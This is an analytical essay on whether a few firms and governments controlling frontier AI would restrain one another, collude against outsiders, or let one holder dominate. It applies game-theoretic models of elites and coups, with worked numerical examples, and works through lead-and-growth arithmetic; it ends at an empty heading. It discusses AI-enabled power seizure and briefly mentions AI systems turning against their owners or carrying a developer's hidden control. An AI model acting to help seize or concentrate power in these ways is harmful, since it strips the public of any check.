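# Would a few firms or states that control advanced AI restrain one another or collude?

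## The question, the AI holders and the possible outcomes

A few firms in the United States and China, and those countries' governments, control most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI may come to do much of the work that rulers and companies now need people to do. Ordinary people would then have less bargaining power, and the main check on any one of these firms or governments might be the others. Researchers disagree about what would happen then. The firms and governments might restrain one another, they might collude against everyone else, or one of them might outgrow the rest.

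An *AI holder* is a firm or state that controls both frontier AI models, meaning the most capable of their time, and the compute to run them at scale. *Compute* is computing power, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. An *outsider* is anyone else the holders affect, such as a citizen, a customer, a smaller firm or almost any other state.

### Why rulers might stop needing people

Every ruler needs people to collect taxes, staff offices and carry weapons, and those people can do the job badly or refuse to do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence may do more than elections to keep a state responsive to its citizens. The army is their clearest example. A government that mistreats the population from which it recruits soldiers risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others revolt. Individual soldiers can also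 refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

AI could loosen each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, most of its tax revenue will come from AI profits rather than wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace the police and soldiers who might have refused orders. Amodei makes the same point about autocracies in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and extends it to democracies, which in his view rest on the economy's need for the population as a whole. He runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he is writing partly about his own company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI-controlled militaries could make coups more likely. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says that strikes and uprisings would have little force once nobody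 needed the strikers.

There is decent evidence that popular leverage once constrained elites. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites a study by Aidt and Jensen in which extensions of the vote across Europe from 1820 to 1938 tracked signs of revolutionary threat. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson explain this by arguing that an elite concedes just enough to make revolt not worth the trouble. Because everyone can see that a promise made under threat may lapse once the threat passes, the elite has to concede something it cannot easily take back, such as the vote. On this account, an elite that never again faced the threat would have no such reason to concede anything new. Whether it could also take back the vote is a separate question, and existing institutions might survive for a long time.

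Nobody has seen what happens when the public loses all its leverage. The nearest case is the *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar income and taxes its people lightly. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens of such states take less part in politics, while the oil money buys the loyalty of elites and the military. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. The mistake matters because a ruler who needs little from the public may still pay it well, even though the public loses its say in government. The comparison is also limited because even an oil state hires human guards, so its ruler still depends on some people.

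The loss of leverage is therefore a serious possibility but not certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts the latter has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. 80,000 Hours lists other reasons the worry could be mistaken. AI progress might not speed up further progress enough to give any developer a lasting advantage. Electorates and the press will fight to keep the power they have. People who distrust their own AI systems may hesitate to use them to seize power, in case the systems turn against them.

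A constitutional rule is a *self-enforcing limit* when a ruler obeys it because breaking it would provoke a response that would leave the ruler worse off than obeying. If the public loses the leverage to respond in this way, somebody else must do so, and the obvious candidates are rival elites with their own AI. They have a motive, because most people who are powerful today would lose out if one group won everything. 80,000 Hours counts this as a main reason for hope.

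However, an AI holder can want to avoid being ruled by a competitor and still be completely indifferent to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar objection to checks and balances in general, which is that institutions' influence on one another can work for people or against them. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway both government policy and public attitudes.

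### Mutual restraint, collusion and dominance

*Mutual restraint* means that each holder keeps within limits because the others would otherwise act against it. The limits might concern how a holder treats its rivals, or how a government treats its citizens. *Collusion* means that holders act together to gain at the expense of outsiders. They can do this without a signed agreement if each tolerates the others' abuses in return for the same treatment. *Dominance* means that one holder becomes stronger than all the others combined and no longer needs their consent. 80,000 Hours describes an economic route to dominance, "outgrowing the world", in which one country or company grows faster than everyone else for long enough to end up with nearly all resources. It considers this speculative, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the two leading developers are so far almost level on model scores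 and revenue.

These outcomes can occur together. The English barons who made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215 did little for the unfree peasants on their own estates. The nobles of Venice bound their doge with strict oaths, and from 1297 all but closed the city's Great Council to new families. Both rulers faced real limits, but most people had no part in setting them.

Modern autocracies often appease the ruling elite while repressing citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), in a review of research on authoritarian rule, treats parliaments and parties in such states as tools for doing both. Amodei extends the idea to relations between states. Several powers might each have strong AI, so that none could overpower another, but each could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to defend itself. Those powers would be restraining one another, but their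 subjects would be no better off for it. Any finding that holders restrain one another therefore leaves open what they are restrained from doing, and to whom.

### Who the holders are in December 2026

Benaich (2026), who invests in AI companies, calls the frontier "a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google" in *The State of AI Report 2026*. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI, acquired by SpaceX) are behind those three. Besides the models it has released, each developer can use *internal models*, which it runs itself and has not released. The developers get chips and data centres from supplier firms, and two governments have authority over these companies.

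| Party | What it controls | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Leading models | Data centres, nearly all rented |
| Google | Leading models, its own chip designs, the largest stock of compute | Broadcom to produce its chips |
| SpaceXAI and Meta | Large data centres, models behind the leaders | Chips; for SpaceX, tenants for its spare capacity |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Data centres that they rent out | Chips; frontier developers as tenants |
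| Nvidia and Huawei | The design and sale of AI chips | Buyers; for Nvidia, US permission to export |
| US government | Law, armed force, export controls | Models and compute in private hands |
| Chinese government | Law, armed force, authority over Chinese developers | Advanced chips in quantity |

Few of these parties fit the definition of a holder on their own. Google comes closest, with leading models and the compute to run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, though it rents some of this to customers. Epoch AI also estimates that five American firms (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting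 smuggled chips or capacity that they rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count by location instead of owner and find that 72% of compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, own very little computing capacity. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, so Google supplies one of its two closest competitors. Musk's companies have a similar arrangement. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and kept Colossus 2 for its own lab, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). By the third quarter Anthropic was providing 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, more than the US government did, and Anthropic can leave the contract from 2027, according to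 a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026).

A firm that rents compute to a competitor can restrain it by cutting off access. But the firm also earns more as the competitor grows, which gives it a reason not to interfere.

Amodei observes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so building the tools of an autocracy would be mostly illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. The US government decides which chips may be exported to China. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and says China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity. He campaigns for tighter export controls, and his company competes with Chinese developers. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August 2026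 the White House also had a plan to vet frontier models before release.

This group could shrink or grow. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a financial crash could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals, as happened with American railroads. But outsiders also have some access to AI. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Still, a capable model is not much of a counterweight without compute. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years.

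### Telling protection from exploitation

A safety pact and a cartel look much the same from outside. In both, competitors talk to one another, agree to do less of something, watch for cheating and punish it. Less output may mean fewer dangerous models, or higher prices and fewer choices, or quite possibly all of these. The slowdown that AI firms agreed to in 2026 can be interpreted as either a safety pact or a cartel.

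In August 2026, before any formal agreement existed, Siegler likened the lull in frontier releases to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Such a rule prevents deaths, but it also keeps the leader in the lead.

Four questions help to tell the cases apart. They can be applied, for example, to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders have endorsed the proposal.

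- Who gains? Profit for the members is not proof of collusion, because a firm can gain from a rule that also makes the public safer. The suspicious case is a gain that comes out of outsiders' pockets or freedoms. Tests that stop dangerous releases benefit nearly everyone, while tests that merely delay a cheaper competitor benefit the incumbents.
- Who is shut out? Exclusion may be from the market or from the room where members write the rules. A standards body could admit every developer to testing and still leave the standards to three companies.
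- Who can check compliance? Checking what a rival has built or is doing without relying on its word is called *verification*. If only members can do it, outsiders have to trust the very parties whose conduct is in doubt. If nobody can, even a well-meant agreement may collapse, since each member will suspect the others of cheating.
- Who can end it? An agreement that any member can leave at will gives outsiders little lasting protection. One that no court or legislature can dissolve is worse, if it turns out to be exploitative. The best arrangement for outsiders is probably one that members find hard to leave and public authorities can still undo.

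An agreement can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the results may change after it is signed. They also depend on which outsiders one considers. For example, a pact between American firms might protect American customers but do nothing for people in Kenya.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show that an outcome follows from stated assumptions, as some do for elites that jointly hold a ruler to limits. They can also reveal unexpected effects. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval. In the model, a single elite has reason to divide the public, but two elites that alternate in power may prefer to unite it, because a cohesive society is harder for the next leader to win over. Competition therefore changes how elites treat the public, but for reasons unrelated to the public's welfare. Formal models cannot establish whether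 their assumptions hold for Google or the Chinese government.

The historical record consists of real decisions with real stakes, but every ruler and cartel in it needed human workers and soldiers, and AI may remove that need. War games and experiments with AI agents can vary one condition at a time and run the same crisis repeatedly, but the players have nothing real to lose. Technical work on verification can show what an inspector would be able to detect, though not whether any holder would let the inspector in.

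The most direct evidence is how firms and governments behaved up to December 2026, since it concerns the holders themselves. But the record is short, and much of it reaches the public through the companies' own announcements. During this period, every holder also still depended on staff who could resign, and governments still depended on taxpayers. Any good behaviour may be partly due to this leverage, which people stand to lose.

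## Models of elites that hold a ruler to limits

Political scientists and economists have long asked how a few powerful people can keep a ruler within limits when no higher authority enforces those limits. Many of their answers use a *game*, a mathematical model that lists the players, the moves open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of moves. An outcome is an *equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing only their own move. These researchers had kings, juntas and ruling parties in mind, so applying their results to AI companies is an inference, and some parts apply better than others.

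### A ruler facing two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that citizens have to coordinate to make officials respect their rights. In the simplest version of the model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens, A and B, to stay in power. The ruler moves first and may violate the rights of one group, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist. A group loses something by resisting, and the ruler falls only if both groups resist.

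The following numbers illustrate the problem but are not Weingast's own. Suppose each group starts with 8 and the ruler with 2, and the ruler can seize 4 from a group. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If both groups resist, they recover whatever the ruler took and the ruler ends up with nothing.

If the ruler robs both groups and neither resists, each is left with 4. If both resist, each has 7, but a group that resists alone ends up with 3. So each group should resist only if it expects the other to. Both resisting and neither resisting are equilibria, and which one occurs depends only on what the groups expect of each other.

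A cleverer ruler robs only A. The groups then face these payoffs:

| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 7, B 7, ruler 0 | A 3, B 8, ruler 6 |
| A stays quiet | A 4, B 7, ruler 6 | A 4, B 8, ruler 6 |

Whatever A does, B gets 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting. A can predict this, so A doesn't resist either. The ruler can make sure B stays out by giving B 1 unit of the loot. B then gets 9 and the ruler keeps 5, which is still more than the 2 the ruler would get by ruling honestly.

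B has a reason to help only if the game continues. Suppose that after B abandons A, A will never help B again, so the ruler can take 4 from B every year from then on. Let *d* be how much B values a unit next year compared with a unit today, somewhere between 0 and 1. The future losses are then worth 4d/(1 − d) today. By staying out, B saves the cost of resisting and pockets a bribe of size *b*. B therefore resists on A's behalf if

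1 + b ≤ 4d/(1 − d).

B needs a *d* of at least 0.2 without a bribe and at least a third with a bribe of 1. Even if the ruler handed over all the loot, a *d* of 0.56 would be enough for B to refuse. Fairly modest concern for the future can therefore sustain the alliance, but does not guarantee it. In another equilibrium, the ruler robs A year after year and B looks away, because neither group expects help from the other.

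The groups also disagree about what counts as a violation. Each notices attacks on its own rights and tends to excuse attacks on the other's. Weingast's solution is a bright line, meaning a constitution or a pact between elites that specifies in advance which acts both groups will resist. The limit then becomes self-enforcing, because the ruler can see that crossing the line would unite the groups and so does not cross it.

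Weingast's historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II rewrote the charters of English towns to keep his Whig opponents out of Parliament, and the rival Tories went along with it. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. Leading Whigs and Tories invited William of Orange to invade in 1688, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things no monarch could do without Parliament's consent, such as raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime. The Tories agreed with the Whigs on limits to the king's power only after the king had attacked them too. Weingast returned to the same three players in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), where he discusses how constitutions often come out of crises.

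A written limit does not enforce itself. Levinson (2011) asks why an institution meant to protect a political promise should be any more stable than the promise. A majority that can break its word can presumably also pack the court that was going to hold it to its word. Weingast's model offers a partial answer: each group can use the text to predict when the other will act, so the text needs no force of its own. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast 2015) applies this to the clause of the US Constitution that restricts the taking of private property. It argues that a durable constitution gives citizens such focal points and also lowers the stakes of politics, so that neither the public nor powerful elites have so much to lose that they would rather break the rules.

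Somebody must also decide in public whether a particular act exceeded the limits. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe legal order as a system in which a shared institution classifies conduct as wrongful or not, and ordinary parties can then do much of the punishing. Bandeira (2024) studies a further weakness, that a leader can bribe or threaten the people a constitution relies on for enforcement, because they have interests of their own.

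### Two AI firms in place of the two groups

Suppose the ruler is a government that uses AI models from two companies, A and B. The government asks A to help it illegally monitor its political opponents. A refuses, and the government threatens to cancel A's contracts. Will B refuse as well?

The assumption that a ruler can single out one group readily applies to governments and AI firms. Governments award contracts, export licences and permits firm by firm, and they can investigate one company but not another.

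A government can buy off a company more easily than the ruler in Weingast's model can buy off a group. When that ruler robs A, B merely keeps what it had. But a company usually gains when its competitor gets hurt, because it can pick up the contract and perhaps some of the staff. In the inequality above, *b* is positive before the government has offered B anything, so B must value the future more to stand by A.

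That interest in the future might be weaker. B helps A because B may be next and expects to need A's help then. A firm that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it will be either far ahead or out of business within two years has little reason to help a competitor now in return for help in year five.

The assumption that two groups are enough looks the most doubtful. In the model, the ruler cannot survive if both A and B resist. A real government could turn to a third company, use an AI model that anyone can download, or seize what it wants by force. A pact to resist would have to include every supplier good enough for the task. That is practically impossible when a mediocre AI model will do, but there may be few enough suppliers for it to work when the task needs the best models and a great deal of compute.

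The bright line probably carries over best. Two competing companies could both adopt a rule such as "No surveillance of citizens without a warrant", and many countries already have that rule in law, so the companies would not have to negotiate one. A later section covers whether companies actually support one another when a government singles one out.

In *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, Ertürk (2019) identifies another difficulty, which is that elites have to deter the state from abusing its power but also rely on it to punish members who defect. Companies are in the same position. If companies A and B promise to resist the government together and B breaks the promise, A's obvious remedy is to sue in that government's courts. They might also need the government's permission to make the agreement, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

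A more basic problem appears when the game includes a third group, C, that cannot resist. Suppose the ruler takes 4 from C, keeps 2 and gives 1 each to A and B. The two firms, which could have objected, are now better off with 9 each, and the ruler is better off with 4. The ruler has still respected the limit that protects A and B. In Weingast's version, A and B included all the citizens, so a limit that protected them protected the whole society. When A and B are firms, the public becomes C, and the firms and the ruler can restrain one another while colluding against the public.

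Outsiders would still benefit if the firms could not set limits on the government that protected only themselves. Courts that stop a government from seizing Google's property without compensation will usually do the same for a shopkeeper. But a rule about how governments may use AI against citizens does little to protect the firms, so they would need other reasons to defend it, such as the views of their staff and customers.

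### Allies who can remove a dictator

In Weingast's game, the ruler and the groups start each round with the same strength as before. The political scientist Milan Svolik dropped that assumption in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) and developed the account in his book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). His players are a dictator and the allies who share power with him, such as generals and ministers.

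He began with how dictators fall. Among 303 post-war dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means, insiders from the government, the army or the security services removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed only about a tenth, and roughly another tenth stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins and foreign armies removed most of the rest. These figures exclude dictators who died naturally or left office under their own regime's rules, so they do not give the odds that a particular dictator will face a coup. Generals also sometimes act because crowds are already in the streets, so public protest contributed to some of the removals by insiders. Even so, the people best placed to remove a dictator have usually been those closest to him. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of this research by Egorov and Sonin (2026), likewise treats palace coups and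 the breakup of a ruler's own coalition as dangers distinct from mass protest.

In Svolik's model, the dictator and his allies agree to share power, but no court will enforce the agreement. The dictator governs day to day, so he can take a little more than his share, for example by giving a regiment to a loyalist. The allies can see this only imperfectly. Their one real sanction is a coup, and coups sometimes fail, with terrible consequences for the plotters. The allies will therefore act only on fairly strong evidence, so the dictator can get away with small gains, each of which makes him harder to remove.

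As an invented example, suppose a coup succeeds only if the allies control more than half of the armed forces, and they start with 60%. Each year the dictator shifts 2 percentage points in his favour, which looks like ordinary reshuffling and doesn't seem worth risking their lives to stop. After five years the allies are down to 50%, and a coup would fail. Svolik calls the situation *contested autocracy* while the allies can still credibly threaten the dictator, and *established autocracy* once they cannot. This helps explain why dictators who survive the first years often remain in power for decades.

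Stalin is the standard example. As general secretary from 1922, he controlled appointments within the Communist Party, a job his colleagues at first considered dull administrative work. By the time they had reason to fear him, his appointees ran the party. Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members elected to the Central Committee in 1934.

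For AI holders, the equivalent of a reassigned regiment might be a better internal model or a data centre rented under another company's name. An AI developer can also gain on its rivals without taking anything from them, by improving its models in private. Rivals who wait for clear evidence may miss their best chance to respond.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader can gain by giving his supporters the power to remove him. A leader needs supporters to defeat rivals, and they will fight only if they expect a reward afterwards. If nobody could punish him for breaking his promises once he had won, sensible people would not believe them in the first place. He can solve this problem with a court or council, where supporters can learn that he has cheated one of them and can together bring him down. A leader who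 is vulnerable in this way can raise a stronger army than one who answers to nobody.

AI threatens this reason for accepting limits more directly than it threatens any other in the literature. A ruler can use automated weapons without promising them a share of the spoils, as human fighters would require. If the ruler also owns the models and compute that run the weapons, there may be no supporters left to convince. If the ruler has to rent the models and compute, the supplier takes the place of Myerson's supporters and can ask for guarantees.

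Rulers' fear of insiders also makes their governments less effective today. Egorov and Sonin describe how dictators put political loyalists in jobs that require competence, and restrict the press even though this makes the bureaucracy work less well. A talented general is useful but could also replace the ruler. A capable, obedient AI system would spare the ruler the choice between competence and loyalty, unless its developer had kept a hidden means of control.

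### Councils that let allies see what the ruler does

If the problem is that allies cannot see a ruler's small gains in power, letting them see more should help. Carles Boix and Svolik develop this idea in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), where they examine why many dictators set up parties, legislatures and advisory councils that could restrict them.

Suppose a dictator has promised his allies half of the state's revenue, which is 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one. This year he gives them 30, and they can't tell whether it was a bad year and he kept his word, or a good year and he took 70 for himself. If they always accept 30, he will claim that every year is bad. If they always revolt, they will take great risks to overthrow him even in years when he was honest. Without better information, they can keep him honest only by sometimes revolting when payments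 are low, so some revolts will be against a ruler who kept his word.

A council that meets regularly and sees the accounts removes most of this uncertainty. The allies can reserve their threat of a coup for real cheating, and the dictator no longer has to fear one after every bad harvest. Because both sides gain, a dictator may create such a body voluntarily. Boix and Svolik examined dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 and found that leaders who governed through such institutions tended to last longer. This does not by itself prove that the institutions were the cause, since a dictator who is already secure may find it easier to tolerate a parliament.

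In the model, however, a council works only while the allies could still act on what they learn by removing the dictator. When the balance of power moves far enough in his favour, he stops consulting them or abolishes the council. So an agreement among AI companies to inspect one another's internal models would reduce suspicion while they were roughly equal in power, but would not restrain a company that had pulled so far ahead that it no longer cared what the others thought.

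The same result should worry outsiders, because better information among the powerful makes any arrangement between them last longer. Inspections that stop AI holders from cheating one another on safety would also help them police a cartel.

### Coalitions that hold because smaller ones would not

The models so far have a single ruler facing everyone else. AI holders are more like a group of unequal peers, any of whom might join with some against the rest. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study such groups in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

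Every player has a known amount of power, which can be guns, money or anything else that decides a fight. A coalition with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone outside it. The survivors divide the gains in proportion to their power, so everyone wants to belong to the smallest winning coalition possible. Promises aren't binding, so after one round of eliminations the survivors can turn on each other under the same rule, and everyone knows this from the beginning.

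Suppose three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and eliminating a player takes more than half of the total power. No player can do this alone, but any two can eliminate the third and gain by it. The 5, for example, gets 5/12 of the gains, or 42%, in the group of three, but would get 5/9, or 56%, with only the 4 as a partner. Once two players remain, however, the stronger has more than half of the remaining power and can eliminate the weaker. The weaker member of any pair would therefore be at risk next, so the 4 won't join the 5 against the 3, the 3 won't join anyone, and all three survive.

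If a player with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22, and the original three together have 12, just over half. They already coexist, so they know they can. The newcomer cannot offer any of them a better deal, because it would outweigh any two of them and could eliminate them later, so the three remove it. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who hopes that rivals will stop a leader, because the strongest player loses without any binding agreement among the others.

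A leader can be excluded even with a smaller lead. If four players have powers of 4, 5, 6 and 7, any three could rule together safely, but each prefers the weakest possible partners, so the players with 4, 5 and 6 combine and exclude the one with 7. In this model, being somewhat stronger than everyone else is dangerous, and a player is safe from the others only with more than half of the total power.

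Adding players does not always make a group more stable. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a group of nearly equal players can last only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15. A group of four will not last, because three members can exclude the fourth and form a stable group. A group of seven will last, because any smaller majority within it would itself be unstable. The model leaves out competition law and shareholders, which protect companies from being excluded, so it should not be taken literally to mean that three leading AI developers are stable and that a fourth of similar strength would upset them. But it is a reason to doubt the common assumption that more competitors always means more safety.

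"Eliminate" can also mean very different things. A member of a junta may be killed, while an AI company might lose access to chips or be bought in a takeover that makes its shareholders rich. When elimination is milder, a weak player has less to fear from joining a conspiracy, so whoever is left out is less protected.

### When one member grows

The paper's example keeps each player's power fixed. What follows is an extension of it, not a result from the paper.

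If three actors again start with power of 3, 4 and 5, and the strongest grows to 8 while the others stay the same, it outweighs the other two, who have 7 between them. It can then eliminate both, so mutual restraint gives way to dominance even though no one has broken a rule.

If the 3 and the 4 see this coming, they could attack while their rival is still at 5, since their combined 7 beats 5. The 4 would be glad to, because it could then eliminate the 3. But the 3 can see that too, and it would rather be eliminated later by the 8 than soon by the 4, so it prefers to wait. The caution that kept all three safe while their strengths were fixed therefore protects the rival as it grows.

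The player with 4 units of power could promise to spare the player with 3, but nothing would enforce the promise. It could do better by giving the weaker player half a unit. Both would then have 3.5, neither could eliminate the other, and they could act together safely. An AI company might do something similar by giving a weaker partner a copy of its best model or part of its compute. Companies rarely do such things for competitors, but they might if they would otherwise lose everything.

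The results also depend on how much of an advantage a coalition needs to win. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for a threshold above one half, which can reasonably represent a world where defence is easier than attack. Suppose the winners need more than 60% of the power. With players of power 3, 4 and 5, the 4 and the 5 together have 75%, enough to eliminate the 3. The 5 would then have only 56% of the remaining power, too little to eliminate the 4. The two strongest can therefore trust each other, and the weakest loses the protection it had when the threshold was one half. With 3, 4 and 8, though, the higher threshold helps the smaller players. The 8 has only 53% of the total, so it cannot win alone, and neither of the others will join it because it could then eliminate its partner.

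| Powers | Share needed to win | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 50% | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 50% | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | More than 50% | 8 alone |
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 60% | 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | More than 60% | All three |

Only the first two rows come from Acemoglu and colleagues. The rows with the higher threshold suggest that technologies that favour defence would delay dominance by a single holder but might make it easier for two leaders to combine against everyone else.

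Soviet history gives a reason to doubt that the 3 would wait. After Stalin died in 1953, the leading figures were Beria, who ran the security police, Malenkov, the premier, and Khrushchev, who led the party apparatus. Malenkov and Khrushchev joined forces against Beria, who was dead by the end of the year. Khrushchev then forced Malenkov out of the premiership in 1955, and Malenkov ended up managing a power station in Kazakhstan. Fear of roughly this sequence is what would make the 3 wait, but Malenkov went ahead. He probably did not think of himself as the weaker partner. He may also have judged, correctly, that losing to Khrushchev would be much better than losing to Beria.

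Conflict can also break out even when everyone fully understands the situation. Powell (2004) shows that large, rapid changes in relative power can lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than some available deal. The declining side would accept a settlement if the rising side compensated it now for its future losses. But if those losses are 30 and there is only 10 to hand over this year, the rising side cannot compensate it fully. A promise to hand over the rest later is not credible, because by then the rising side will be too strong to be held to it. If power shifted slowly, each year's losses might be small enough to compensate as they arose.

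### What the models assume about power and time

All of these results depend on the players knowing roughly how strong everyone is. In the game with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, each player can add up the numbers. AI holders can count one another's chips to some extent, because data centres are large and chipmakers report sales, but they know much less about one another's internal models. If the player with a strength of 5 secretly has 8, the other two will go on acting as though they were safe. They may also make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was never going to outgrow them.

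The models also assume that power stays stable long enough for a threat made today to be carried out later. Generals lose regiments over years, but an AI developer whose systems help build the next ones could gain power much faster, though how fast is uncertain. Weingast's model depends on stability too, since B helps A only because it expects to face the same kind of ruler, with the same need for support, in later rounds.

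Whether rivals can restrain a holder also depends on how quickly they respond. The *detection lag* is the time between a holder breaking an agreement and the others finding out. They then have to agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose the holder with 5 grows by 10% a month while the 3 and the 4 stand still. It passes their combined total of 7 in the fourth month, so rivals who need two months to notice and two more to organise are too late. If it grew by 10% a year, they would have more than three years. The next section examines how large a lead would have to be, and how quickly it would have to grow, before rivals could no longer restrain the holder.

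The strongest objection to using any of these models is that AI weakens all of their main assumptions at once. It makes strength harder to observe and quicker to change, and it may shorten the time available to respond. This objection is serious, but it applies more to leads in software, which is easy to hide and quick to copy, than to leads that depend on new data centres. Data centres take a long time to build and need a lot of electricity, so a lead based on them would develop more slowly and be more visible, which is closer to what the models describe. AI might also help rivals monitor one another, making strength easier to observe.

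## How large a lead would break the balance

A *lead* is how far one holder's AI is ahead of a rival's, and people usually measure it in months. The coalition models in the previous section depend instead on the holders' relative strength. If AI improves slowly, a lead of a few months hardly matters. But if AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the same lead could make a holder too strong for anyone to stop.

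### From months to multiples

Let capability mean the amount of research that a holder's AI systems can do in a day, counted as the number of human researchers who could do as much. If two holders follow the same path and capability doubles at a steady rate, then

ratio of capability = 2^(lead / doubling time).

With a six-month lead, the leader's systems do 1.4 times as much research as the follower's if the doubling time is 12 months, 4 times as much if it is 3 months, and 64 times as much if it is 1 month. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, so the speed of progress matters at least as much as who is ahead. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

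*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the research effort of all AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, with efficiency gains contributing a factor of 10 and additional chips a factor of 2.5. At a 25-fold rate, research effort doubles about every 2.6 months, so a developer six months ahead would have had a fivefold advantage. Leads of several months were common at the time but did not let anyone dominate, because AI still did only a small share of the research.

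The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out in the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for years. If AI did most of the AI research and greatly accelerated it, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now. Cotra sees a good chance that whoever is a few months ahead at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

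This depends on a feedback loop that may not happen, in which AI researchers build better AI researchers. Photocopiers made researchers more productive, including those who designed photocopiers, but photocopier technology did not improve explosively. The loop sustains itself only if doubling the research effort makes AI software at least twice as good, and continues to do so over many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successors, but the second improves performance only by a factor of 1.5, progress fades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the odds of a lasting acceleration at roughly even.

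### When growth itself accelerates

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the ratio grows even though both holders follow the same path and the follower's lag in time does not increase.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an economy of size e^(t²), where t is time in arbitrary units. A leader one unit of time ahead has an economy of size e^((t+1)²), which is e^(2t+1) times as large as its rival's. That ratio is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, it would stay at about 2.7.

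Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies a similar idea to countries. It uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which a larger economy grows faster because it can put more output into AI and robots, which then produce more output. For example, if k is 0.001 and two economies start at 60 and 40, they grow at first by about 6% and 4% a year. They reach 150 and 67 after ten years, and 600 and 100 after fifteen, so the larger one's share of the total rises from 60% to 86%. The equation soon gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only apply until some limit sets in. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

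Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To avoid this, a country would need more than half of world output before it cut off trade. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have it. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country makes every part of a chip. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would stay above half.

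A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equal parties cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. In the coalition model, the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stayed together because they foresaw a similar risk. Forethought doubts that the same reasoning would hold here, because a shared ideology might unite the bloc, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

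### What a close race does to caution

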